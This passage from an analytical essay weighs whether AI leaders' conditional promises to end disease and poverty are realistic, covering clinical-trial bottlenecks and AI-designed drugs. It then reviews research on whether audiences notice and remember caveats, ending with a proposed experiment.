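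That comparison is weaker than it looks, because published knowledge can double without understanding doubling, and Javorsky writes that up to 70 per cent of biomedical findings fail to replicate. She also calls cancer mortality largely flat, but the fall of 2 per cent a year that Amodei cites would cut death rates by about a quarter in 14 years. Her example is oesophageal cancer, which killed her father. Five-year survival was 20 per cent when she looked it up for him and is 21.9 per cent now, but survival has improved more for other cancers. She is more convincing on the individual steps between an idea and a treated patient.

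### Measurement, data and animals

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can quickly solve a biology problem that people had worked on for decades. But according to Transformer, it had unusual advantages. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a large, well-organized collection of known structures. The developers knew the output should be a 3D shape, and scientists already had ways to check it. Cancer research has no equivalent collection. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and the right output might be a pill or a living cell.

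Researchers can't assemble the missing data quickly. Measuring a cell's contents kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment, and nobody can watch those same cells become resistant to a drug. Javorsky's model for what governments should fund is the UK Biobank, which has tracked 500,000 people for some 20 years. She told the Center for Humane Technology that recent headlines about AI predicting Alzheimer's ten years early were based on its data. The AI involved was ordinary machine learning, and following the participants took the most time.

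Old records are a poor substitute for newly collected data. Javorsky writes that hospitals set up electronic health records to maximise billing and that laboratories kept many results in paper notebooks. AI can probably clean up many of these records, but it cannot recover measurements that nobody took.

Javorsky also argues from physics, writing that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe even if graphics processors covered the Earth. That rules out computing a cure from first principles, but AI can also learn shortcuts from examples, as AlphaFold did instead of simulating every atom of a protein. It is an open question how many such shortcuts AI could learn for medicine from the available data.

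Researchers then test candidate drugs in animals, usually mice, and Javorsky says 97 per cent of mouse cures fail in people. AI already helps predict which compounds will be toxic, because chemists have large libraries of compounds with known effects on people. It helps less with predicting whether a drug will work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biology experiments, which require many small decisions based on faint signals. Even perfect robots would have to wait for results from the animals, and Kimmel said nobody can scale up measurements of how long a primate lives.

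### Trials

Trials in people usually have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
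| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 per cent. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo puts it at about 10 per cent, and her figure for phase 3 alone, 57.8 per cent, is roughly double the FDA's. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo responds to an interview in which Amodei speculated that better drugs would make trials much faster, so that "they will take one year". She objects that he confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. A company that is sure of its drug still has to recruit patients, ship vials to hospitals and wait for the results.

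Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. Research and development as a whole can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026) in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* If AI made everything before the regulatory pipeline instantaneous, a 15-year process would still take about seven and a half years, which is only twice as fast. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten requires roughly a tenfold speed-up. That would leave a year and a half for the entire process, so the forecast depends on his one-year trials.

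AI might partly get around the length of clinical trials by sending hundreds of drugs into them at once, and progress would be rapid once those drugs started to come out. But if trials still took as long as they do now, the first drugs would emerge seven or eight years after the surge began, leaving two or three years of Amodei's promised decade for nearly all the cures.

People who develop drugs made much the same objection to his ten-year claim. Dave Ricks of Eli Lilly wrote, in a post that Marcus reproduces, that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that human trials set the pace for everything else. He also called the map of biology "largely a blank page" and expected steady, incremental progress. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s. He thought it realistic to turn advanced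 cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now do with HIV. Topol went further and called the goal impossible, as did Lauterbach, according to Constantin.

Ricks's company sells drugs that a medical revolution would replace, though it would also profit from developing new ones faster. Topol has no obvious reason to play down medical AI. Their objections would still apply even if everyone knew that AI was perfectly safe.

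### The drugs that are furthest along

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Three candidates are close enough to have dates.

| Drug | Condition | Stage in November 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | FDA review | Decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 | Main results due in October 2029 |
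| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Two phase 3 trials | Main results due between late 2028 and early 2029 |

None of them treats cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness, the conditions that Amodei named.

Zasocitinib works well against psoriasis. In two large trials, about 70 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a head-to-head study it cleared the skin completely in 35 per cent of patients, against 14 per cent for its rival Sotyktu. It is less clear that zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* calls it "an AI-designed molecule", but Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Nimbus's head of research rejects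 the label "first AI-approved drug".

He also dates the compound to 2020. If the FDA approves it in March, it will have taken about seven years to reach the market. The FDA's priority review will account for only about six months of that, so a faster review would have made little difference. Psoriasis also suits quick trials, since a doctor can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because generative AI produced both the molecule and the idea of which protein to block. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the top dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its phase 3 trial, calling this a world first for generative AI. The trial will give about 320 people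 a year of treatment, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well.

Bilodeau reports that drugs developed with AI have so far done better than others in phase 1, but that the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics' candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. One would expect roughly this pattern if AI were better at chemistry than at understanding disease, since phase 1 mostly tests safety. With so few drugs in the sample, it could also be luck.

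### After approval

A drug that works can still fail to reach the people who need it. Researchers used AI to find the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Javorsky blames the market. People take antibiotics briefly, and doctors hold new ones in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so a company that pays for the trials may never earn the money back.

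Cancer drugs have the opposite problem, since they are profitable but often unaffordable. CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack a tumour, costs more than $400,000. Javorsky thinks that cells from donors could cut the price to between $10,000 and $20,000, and that AI could make manufacturing cheaper. Bob Li, who heads medical affairs for cancer at the drug company AstraZeneca, goes further, arguing in McKinsey's *AstraZeneca’s Bob Li on the MARS mission to eliminate cancer* that access has overtaken scientific discovery as the biggest barrier to a cure.

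AI can lower the cost of making a treatment, but it doesn't determine what the manufacturer charges, what an insurer covers or whether there is a hospital nearby.

### Why progress in mathematics has been faster

The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can make great discoveries. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

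Mathematics has complete rules and nearly instant checking, so a clever system can try an idea, find the mistake and try again thousands of times a day. Javorsky expects AI to transform mathematics and physics for this reason. In medicine, the main trial of the drug rentosertib will take about three years to produce an equivalent result. Her doubts about medicine are therefore not based on doubts about how clever AI will become.

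Some of the success should transfer to drug design, because designing a molecule to fit a known protein is more like a mathematical puzzle than running a cancer trial is. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* describes this preclinical stage as "a very machine learning-shaped problem" and the focus of most current work. The more AI speeds up this stage, though, the larger the share of the remaining development time spent waiting for patients.

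*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, already shows signs of this. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. These are impressions from scientists in general, and a long backlog is not a problem if AI also helps to pick the best ideas. Still, the backlog seems to be forming where Javorsky and Teslo would expect it.

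### Amodei's reply

Amodei anticipated most of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked readers to imagine AI as a virtual biologist that does everything a human biologist does, including designing experiments, directing laboratory work and inventing new ways to measure. He argued that much of biology's progress came from a small number of tools, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, and that with more talent, scientists could have found them sooner. If he is right, today's limits on measurement come partly from a shortage of intelligence. That is a good answer to Transformer's point about biopsies, because someone may invent a way to look inside a cell without killing it.

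His answer on trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb shows how much this matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a trial needs roughly

n = 16/d²

patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 in each group. A strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25.

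Teslo's best counterexample is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. A rat model predicts human results so well that 83.7 per cent of phase 3 trials succeed. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because each trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. The trials are this large and long because fractures are rare and researchers need to observe enough of them. Companies evidently lost interest even though their drugs were likely to succeed.

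But a high success rate is not the same as a large effect. Suppose that 2 per cent of untreated patients (an invented figure) break a bone each year, and that a new drug prevents every fracture. A trial with 300 people in each group would then see about six fractures in a year, all of them on placebo. The probability that all six would fall in one group by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent, so a one-year trial of 600 people would be enough to show that the drug works. Teslo mentions in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. She doubts that this is a general solution, but it would be if AI regularly produced drugs that good.

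Even a very effective drug has to be safe. If none of 300 treated patients has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about one person in 100. Ruling out a harm that affects one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 treated patients, and a harm that appears after five years takes five years to find. Someone dying of cancer may reasonably ignore such undetected risks, but a healthy 50-year-old who wants to prevent Alzheimer's probably should not.

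In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei asks regulators to start deciding now what evidence from AI they would accept. His examples include predicting toxicity to avoid tests in several animal species, choosing doses more accurately, and using "synthetic" control groups, which reduce the number of volunteers a trial must recruit. He also wants AI to develop surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a change in the blood that reliably predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. Without reforms, he writes, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". This concedes a good deal to his critics, because it makes the cures depend on legislators and regulators as well as on safe AI.

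Teslo also wants surrogate endpoints, and cites evidence that they attract investment. A 2015 study found 112 per cent more private research investment in blood cancers, where the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints for about 92 per cent of approvals, than in solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time. But getting a good marker accepted may be harder than finding one. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, and she blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process.

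Amodei and Teslo differ most over early trials. According to Transformer, Amodei would require less of these trials, whereas Teslo wants more of them to happen, and sooner. She argues that most AI systems for drug development learn from data on cells and animals, and that they will not design drugs that are almost certain to succeed until they have much more human data, which comes from trials. She would copy Australia, where an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. People in the industry told her that this gets drugs into patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

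The FDA is moving in her direction. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) reports that the agency's 2027 budget request includes a notification pathway for some early studies. In April the agency also began following two cancer-drug trials in real time with AI and other tools, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). Both changes should save time, but neither shortens the time a tumour takes to respond to treatment.

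Amodei and Teslo agree that institutions have to change, but they disagree about whether AI can find dramatically effective drugs before it has learned from many more human patients. The three most advanced drug candidates can't resolve this disagreement, because people designed them with much weaker AI than exists now.

### Growth and poverty

The promise to end poverty depends even more on people outside the AI companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei was less confident that AI could deal with inequality and economic growth than that it could invent new technologies, because human constraints play a larger part in an economy. He described a hopeful scenario in which developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income of roughly $2,000 a person would reach about $12,400 in ten years, compared with about $3,000 at 4 per cent a year.

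That scenario depends on growth reaching poor people. If an economy doubles while the share of income going to its poorest tenth falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the poorest tenth has the same income as before.

The world could already afford to end extreme poverty. Roughly 800 million people were below the World Bank's line of $3 a day in 2025. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost about $880 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of world output after adjusting for prices. Delivering money to people in war zones or under corrupt governments is much harder than this sum suggests. Growth has also lifted far more people out of poverty than aid has, most famously in China, but that growth happened where poor people lived.

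Economists at the International Monetary Fund doubt that AI will follow that pattern. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) modelled how exposed countries are to AI, how prepared they are for it and whether they can get the technology. They estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access narrowed the gap in their model but probably would not close it. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 100 companies, mainly in the United States and China, account for 40 per cent of global corporate spending on research and development.

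These forecasts assume AI much weaker than the kind Amodei expects, so they may understate both the growth and the gap. More recently, he has worried about AI that replaces human thinking in general. He wrote in June that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where creating wealth is easy but "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" is hard.

He proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, a basic income, which taxes on AI companies or capital gains could fund. He writes mainly about US policy, though he thinks most of his recommendations apply elsewhere. But a country can adopt them only if it has something to tax. If the profits arise in California, an American basic income could end poverty in Ohio without helping Malawi, unless American voters agreed to send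 money abroad or the companies donated it.

AI developers mainly control only one of the conditions below, and they share that control with governments. A company head who promises an end to disease or poverty is largely promising things that other people would have to do.

| Promise | Condition | Who controls it | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | AI systems are safe | AI developers and governments | Help with safety research |
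| End disease | Researchers measure enough people for long enough | Research funders, hospitals and volunteers | New instruments and faster analysis |
| End disease | Laboratory tests predict what happens in people | Laboratories, and regulators who decide which tests count | Prediction of toxicity and doses |
| End disease | Trials recruit enough patients and follow them | Drug companies and patients; nobody controls how fast a disease develops | Stronger drugs, which need smaller trials |
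| End disease | Regulators accept early signs of benefit | Regulators, and companies that hold old trial data | Candidate markers |
| End disease | Approval systems cope with many more drugs | Legislatures and regulators | Drafting and real-time monitoring |
| End disease | Patients can get and afford the treatment | Manufacturers, insurers and health ministries | Cheaper manufacturing |
| End poverty | Growth reaches poor countries | Their governments and businesses, and foreign investors | Cheap expertise, where people have power and internet access |
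| End poverty | People who lose their jobs have another income | Employers and legislatures | New kinds of work, possibly |
| End poverty | Rich countries share gains that arise at home | Their voters and governments, and AI companies | Wealth to share |

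## Whether audiences notice and remember conditions

Critics say the public hears a promise without its condition, while defenders say people fill in the condition themselves or can easily find it. Researchers have tested similar questions for years, though mostly with news about food, cancer and vaccines.

Most of these experiments test hedges such as "may", disclaimers on packaging, or caveats (sentences that admit a limitation), rather than conditions in the strict sense. Readers can use a caveat like "this was an observational study" to judge how far to trust a finding, whereas "if AI is built safely" states what has to happen before the benefit follows. The results apply to conditional claims about AI only if people treat caveats and conditions in roughly the same way.

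### From press release to news story

News stories routinely leave out the limitations of research, a practice Jensen (2007) calls "streamlining" in *Simplifying Science*. People usually blame reporters for this. A group of psychologists at Cardiff University checked whether the limitations were already missing when the research reached reporters.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the journal article behind it and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article did, for example by turning "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" into "drinking wine increases cancer risk".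 (Their coding scheme calls the "might" version "conditional", but it is only a hedge.)

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Releases with it, 2011 | News with it, 2011: release exaggerated / not | Releases with it, 2014–15 | News with it, 2014–15: release exaggerated / not |
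|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% / 18% | 27% | 82% / 16% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% / 10% | 21% | 72% / 9% |
| Giving stronger advice | 40% | 58% / 17% | 51% | 49% / 60% |

The result for advice did not replicate, possibly because exaggerated advice was poorly defined. If a study linked chocolate to lower disease risk and a reporter sensibly added that readers shouldn't overindulge, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration. The other two results replicated well. In the 2011 sample, about seven in ten news stories that exaggerated a causal claim were based on a press release that had already exaggerated it.

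Exaggerating didn't clearly help the universities get news coverage. In 2011, 57 per cent of press releases with an exaggerated causal claim got into the news, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Bratton and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so universities may have some reason to exaggerate.

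Caveats also tend to pass from press releases into news. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) added releases from leading journals, bringing the total to 996. Only 14 per cent of the relevant releases included a caveat about inferring a cause. When a release did, 46 per cent of the resulting stories also included one, compared with 10 per cent when it did not.

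These are only correlations, so the group then ran a randomised trial. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, persuaded nine British press offices to send them 312 releases before publication. They randomly chose which ones to edit. Some edits matched the wording of the main claim to the evidence, and others explicitly stated whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse the changes. The team then examined 2,257 news stories.

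The trial was less decisive than planned because many press offices had started writing more cautiously on their own and others rejected the edits, which left the edited and unedited groups quite similar. Statements about cause appeared in 15 per cent of stories from the group meant to have them and 10 per cent from the other, a difference that could be due to chance. When the team instead sorted the releases by whether the final version contained such a statement, it appeared in 20 per cent of stories from releases that had one and under 1 per cent from those that did not. This comparison is not randomised, and careful releases may differ in other ways, but it is hard to see where else most of those reporters would have got the statement.

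Even on the more favourable figure, four out of five stories left the statement out. Caution within the claim itself was more likely to reach the news. For observational studies, 56 per cent of news headlines were cautious when the release's headline was, compared with 23 per cent when it was not. Reporters probably keep this kind of caution more often because they can drop a separate caveat by stopping early, but have to rewrite the claim to remove a "may".

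This suggests putting the condition in the same sentence as the promised cure when making a claim about AI. That might not be enough, because an "if" clause is easier to cut than a "may", and the viral post about Amodei's prediction cut his. Reporters also cover AI companies from videos, essays and posts that no press officer has condensed. The finding that caveats did not reduce coverage probably still applies, because newspapers will report what the head of a large AI company says about cancer with or without an "if".

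### What readers take from a caveat

The Cardiff group also tested readers directly. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019), Bott, Bratton and colleagues gave 164 people nine short science stories online. One reported that extra testosterone makes people worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Each participant saw three stories without a caveat, three with a general caveat saying more research was needed, and three that also gave a specific reason for doubt, such as the simplicity of the task.

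The general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the specific one by about 19. Ratings of interest hardly changed. In further experiments, readers found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats, and journalism students in a mock newsroom thought them just as newsworthy. There was no clear sign that the effect depended on education.

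So readers do notice caveats, but another of the experiments raises doubts about what they learn from them. Bott and colleagues wrote nonsense caveats, which presented something as a limitation when it wasn't one. In the testosterone story, for instance, the "one caveat" was that the hormone also activated a part of the brain involved in seeing faces. Readers still rated the researchers as about 6 points less confident than when there was no caveat. The same fact had no such effect when the story introduced it as "an exciting development".

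Readers evidently responded in part to the word "caveat". A listener who hears "if we do this right" might likewise notice the condition and conclude that the speaker is careful, without learning that the cures depend on safety.

These experiments also provide little evidence about memory, because participants gave their ratings right after each story. Bott and colleagues describe one type of older study in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire, and then that the closet was empty. Many still mention the cylinders when asked about the cause. A condition that follows a promise may likewise lose its effect, though it should be easier to absorb than a correction, since it limits the promise without contradicting it. None of these studies tested an essay that states its condition on page one and its promises thirty pages later.

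Readers can also take a cautious claim to be stronger than it is. Scientists write "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to avoid saying that X causes Y, but Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people read it as a causal claim.

Listeners might make a similar inference from a company's claim that "if managed well, AI could bring cures within reach." People seldom advertise a benefit they expect not to achieve, so listeners might infer that the company expects to manage AI well and treat the "if" as a formality. They would then believe the claim unconditionally, even though no one had left out the condition. Gershman and Ullman did not test this kind of sentence, but their result makes the possibility worth taking seriously.

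### Disclaimers on food labels

American food packaging is a long-running test of attaching qualifications to attractive promises. The FDA lets companies print some weakly supported health claims if a disclaimer describes the strength of the evidence.

Packaging World's *Qualified health claims may mislead* describes an FDA working paper that compared four kinds of disclaimer on health claims, two using words and two using grades like those on a school report. The worded versions did "not correctly convey" how strong the evidence was meant to be. According to The Tan Sheet's *Qualified Claims Language And Grading Confuses Consumers*, the grades could make people more sceptical of the science behind claims with no disclaimer, which have the best evidence, than of the science behind claims that had one. Perhaps shoppers took a printed grade, even a mediocre one, as a sign that somebody had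 checked.

Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims* reports an industry study in which only 22 per cent of consumers could rank the FDA's three disclaimers by strength. Three disclaimers can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

The FDA tried again with claims about olive oil, omega-3 fatty acids and green tea. Its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* counts a disclaimer as successful if people rate the evidence for a claim as weaker with the disclaimer than without it. The report-card grades in the earlier study seem to have failed this standard, although it sounds very low. It would also be a fair standard for conditions. A condition fails if people who read "if AI is built safely, it will cure cancer" come away with the same beliefs as people who read "AI will cure cancer".

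Some shoppers also misunderstand what a disclaimer is about. Berhaupt-Glickstein and Hallman (2017), in *Communicating scientific evidence in qualified health claims*, note that consumers read statements about the evidence linking a nutrient to a disease as verdicts on the whole product. They also counted 36 different formats among 53 claims, which probably added to the confusion. An investor could similarly misread "if managed well" as reassurance about how Anthropic manages AI, when the phrase describes what the cures depend on.

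Results from food labels may not carry over to claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, tested made-up food advertisements and warned that small changes in wording or placement could greatly affect how people interpret them. Food labels also grade evidence on a scale that shoppers have never learned. The phrase "if AI is built safely" is plainer, so more people may understand it, but many of them will look at it for no longer than they would at a label.

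### Whether admitting limits costs trust

Speakers may leave out conditions because they fear that they will sound unsure of themselves. The evidence suggests that this fear is mostly unfounded.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) summarises an influential early experiment that Jakob Jensen ran in 2008. College students read a news article about cancer research that discussed the study's limitations either at some length or hardly at all. When the scientists who did the research raised the limitations themselves, students trusted both them and the journalists more, and thought them no less expert. A later team repeated the experiment in shopping malls and found that only the journalists gained credibility.

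In *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues also found that, among 1,082 participants, those who read about the limitations were less fatalistic about cancer. People who regularly hear of cures that never arrive might reasonably become more fatalistic, but the experiment was too short to show that.

Stating uncertainty in words can reduce trust in a number more than giving a range does. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with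 the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell much less, and only with the verbal statement.

In a later experiment, van der Bles and colleagues put only the word "estimated" before the number. Readers did not think it was any less certain than a number with no qualification. If hedges on AI claims work the same way, a "potentially" or an "I think" may protect the speaker without informing anyone.

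The team also changed a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Adding a range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with 10,519 people and COVID-19 statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

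One of two recent reviews of this research, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies found no effect in either direction. According to Reporterzy.info, 27 of the experiments used made-up news texts, so the BBC test remains unusual.

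Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, separated different kinds of uncertainty across 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09, where d again compares the effect with the spread between people), while reporting that experts disagree slightly lowered it (d = −0.12). With d = 0.09, a random reader of the uncertain version would rate its credibility higher than a random reader of the certain version only 52 to 53 per cent of the time. A condition about safe AI admits a gap in knowledge and may also remind people that experts disagree, so it could shift trust a little in either direction.

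An average close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as the reverse. Prior beliefs may explain part of the split. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that people lose trust when someone adds uncertainty to evidence they already agree with. If they are right, adding a condition to a claim about AI's benefits would annoy AI enthusiasts most, and a company that talks mainly to enthusiasts would hear more complaints about its conditions than it would from the general public.

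These experiments mostly concern present facts or completed research. People already know that the future is uncertain, so hearing that a cure might not come should surprise them less than learning that official unemployment figures are rough. But van der Bles and colleagues point out that people dislike uncertainty when they have to make decisions about the future, so someone deciding whether to buy shares might react worse to a condition than a newspaper reader would.

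The best-known harm from leaving out uncertainty is a later loss of trust. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) gave people either a certain or an uncertain announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. Everyone then learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had received the uncertain version. The researchers concluded that unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage in the long run.

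A promise to end cancer within a decade follows the same pattern over a much longer time. A company that sells shares this year gets the early benefit, and whoever speaks for it in 2036 will have to deal with any damage.

### Sharing and summarising

A reader who understands a careful claim may still not pass it on. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than 2 million posts about research on Twitter, now X. Posts that were one standard deviation more uncertain than the same person's usual posts got about 4 per cent fewer reposts. People whose posts were generally more uncertain by the same measure got about 10 per cent fewer reposts.

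They then ran an experiment with 292 people, using ChatGPT to write a certain and an uncertain version of each of ten posts. The certain version of one post said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic improves protein absorption, while the uncertain version said the study "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39).

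Participants rated the information in the post, whereas the review by Dries, Schneider and colleagues covers trust in the source. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that uncertainty has little effect on trust. In the number experiments, verbal uncertainty similarly reduced trust in the figure more than trust in the people behind it. "Might potentially" is also a much heavier hedge than most writers would use.

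Uncertainty reduces sharing slightly. A post that would have got 1,000 reposts gets about 960 if it is one standard deviation more uncertain. That difference is too small to explain why one version of a claim reaches millions of people and another reaches hundreds, but writers who want attention may notice that careful posts are shared less. Stavrova and colleagues measured uncertainty in general, and nobody in their experiment chose between a promise with an "if" and one without. A striking condition, such as "if it doesn't kill us first", might even make a claim spread faster.

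Many people now use chatbots to summarise long texts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models often left out details that limited a study's conclusions. For example, a summary might say that a drug helps patients in general when it had only helped the patients in one trial. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Most models made broader claims than the original text even when instructed to be accurate, and newer models tended to do worse.

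All ten models are now old, and the trend among them is a poor guide to how current models behave. The type of error is still relevant, because *Machines of Loving Grace* is the sort of text that people ask a chatbot to shorten. A summary could describe every cure correctly and leave out "if everything goes right", which is only four words in an essay of many thousands. Anyone can check this by asking several current models for many one-paragraph summaries and counting how many include the condition.

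### How to test claims about AI

None of these experiments varied the condition in a promise about AI. Ordinary opinion polls would not show whether people notice such a condition either. If a pollster asks whether AI will cure most cancers within ten years, someone who says yes may be assuming that AI will be safe, or may never have thought about safety. Someone who says no may doubt that clinical trials can move that fast. Asking whether people trust AI companies has the same problem, since they can distrust a company without noticing that its promise lacks a condition. So even if Amodei is right that most people find the cancer promise deceptive, his remark doesn't show which part of it they object to.

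A better test would randomly assign people to read one of five versions of the same promise.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | "AI will cure most cancers within ten years." |
| Hedged | "AI may cure most cancers within ten years." |
| Condition first | "If AI is built safely, it will cure most cancers within ten years." |
| Condition after | "AI will cure most cancers within ten years. That depends on building it safely." |
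| Distant condition | An article that states the condition in its opening lines and makes the promise 1,000 words later |

Participants would first answer an open question about what could stop the prediction from coming true, because mentioning safety beforehand would give the answer away. If people who read the unconditional version mention unsafe AI as often as those who read the conditional one, the defenders are right that readers assume the condition without being told. If they mention only failed trials or high prices, that would support the critics.

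The researchers would then ask readers how likely it is that AI will be safe, that it will cure most cancers, that it will cure them if it is safe, and that it will cure them if it is not. A hedge should mainly lower the overall probability of a cure. A condition should widen the gap between the last two answers, which was 0.4 in the invented example at the start. If the hedged and conditional versions produce the same answers, readers are probably noticing only a cautious tone, as they did with the nonsense caveats.

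Researchers would also ask participants whether they would accept a two-year delay to make AI safer. This would directly test critics' fear that the unconditional promise makes people reject such delays.

To measure memory, half of the participants would answer a week after reading. They should not also answer on the day they read, because questions about safety would remind them of the condition. Five versions and two answer dates make ten groups. By the same rule of thumb as for drug trials, detecting a modest effect of d = 0.2 takes 400 people per group, or 4,000 in total. If a quarter of the people in the delayed groups fail to come back, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,700, which is less than half the size of the COVID-19 statistics experiment. Detecting an effect as small as d = 0.1 would take four times as many people.

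The same study could measure how conditions get lost as people repeat a claim. Each participant would write a one-sentence post telling a friend what the text said, and a new participant would read only that post and write another. If 70 per cent of writers kept the condition at each step, about a third of the posts would still have it after three steps. Some of the writers could be chatbots, to test whether they drop conditions more or less often than people do.

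## What speakers owe their audiences in ethics and in law

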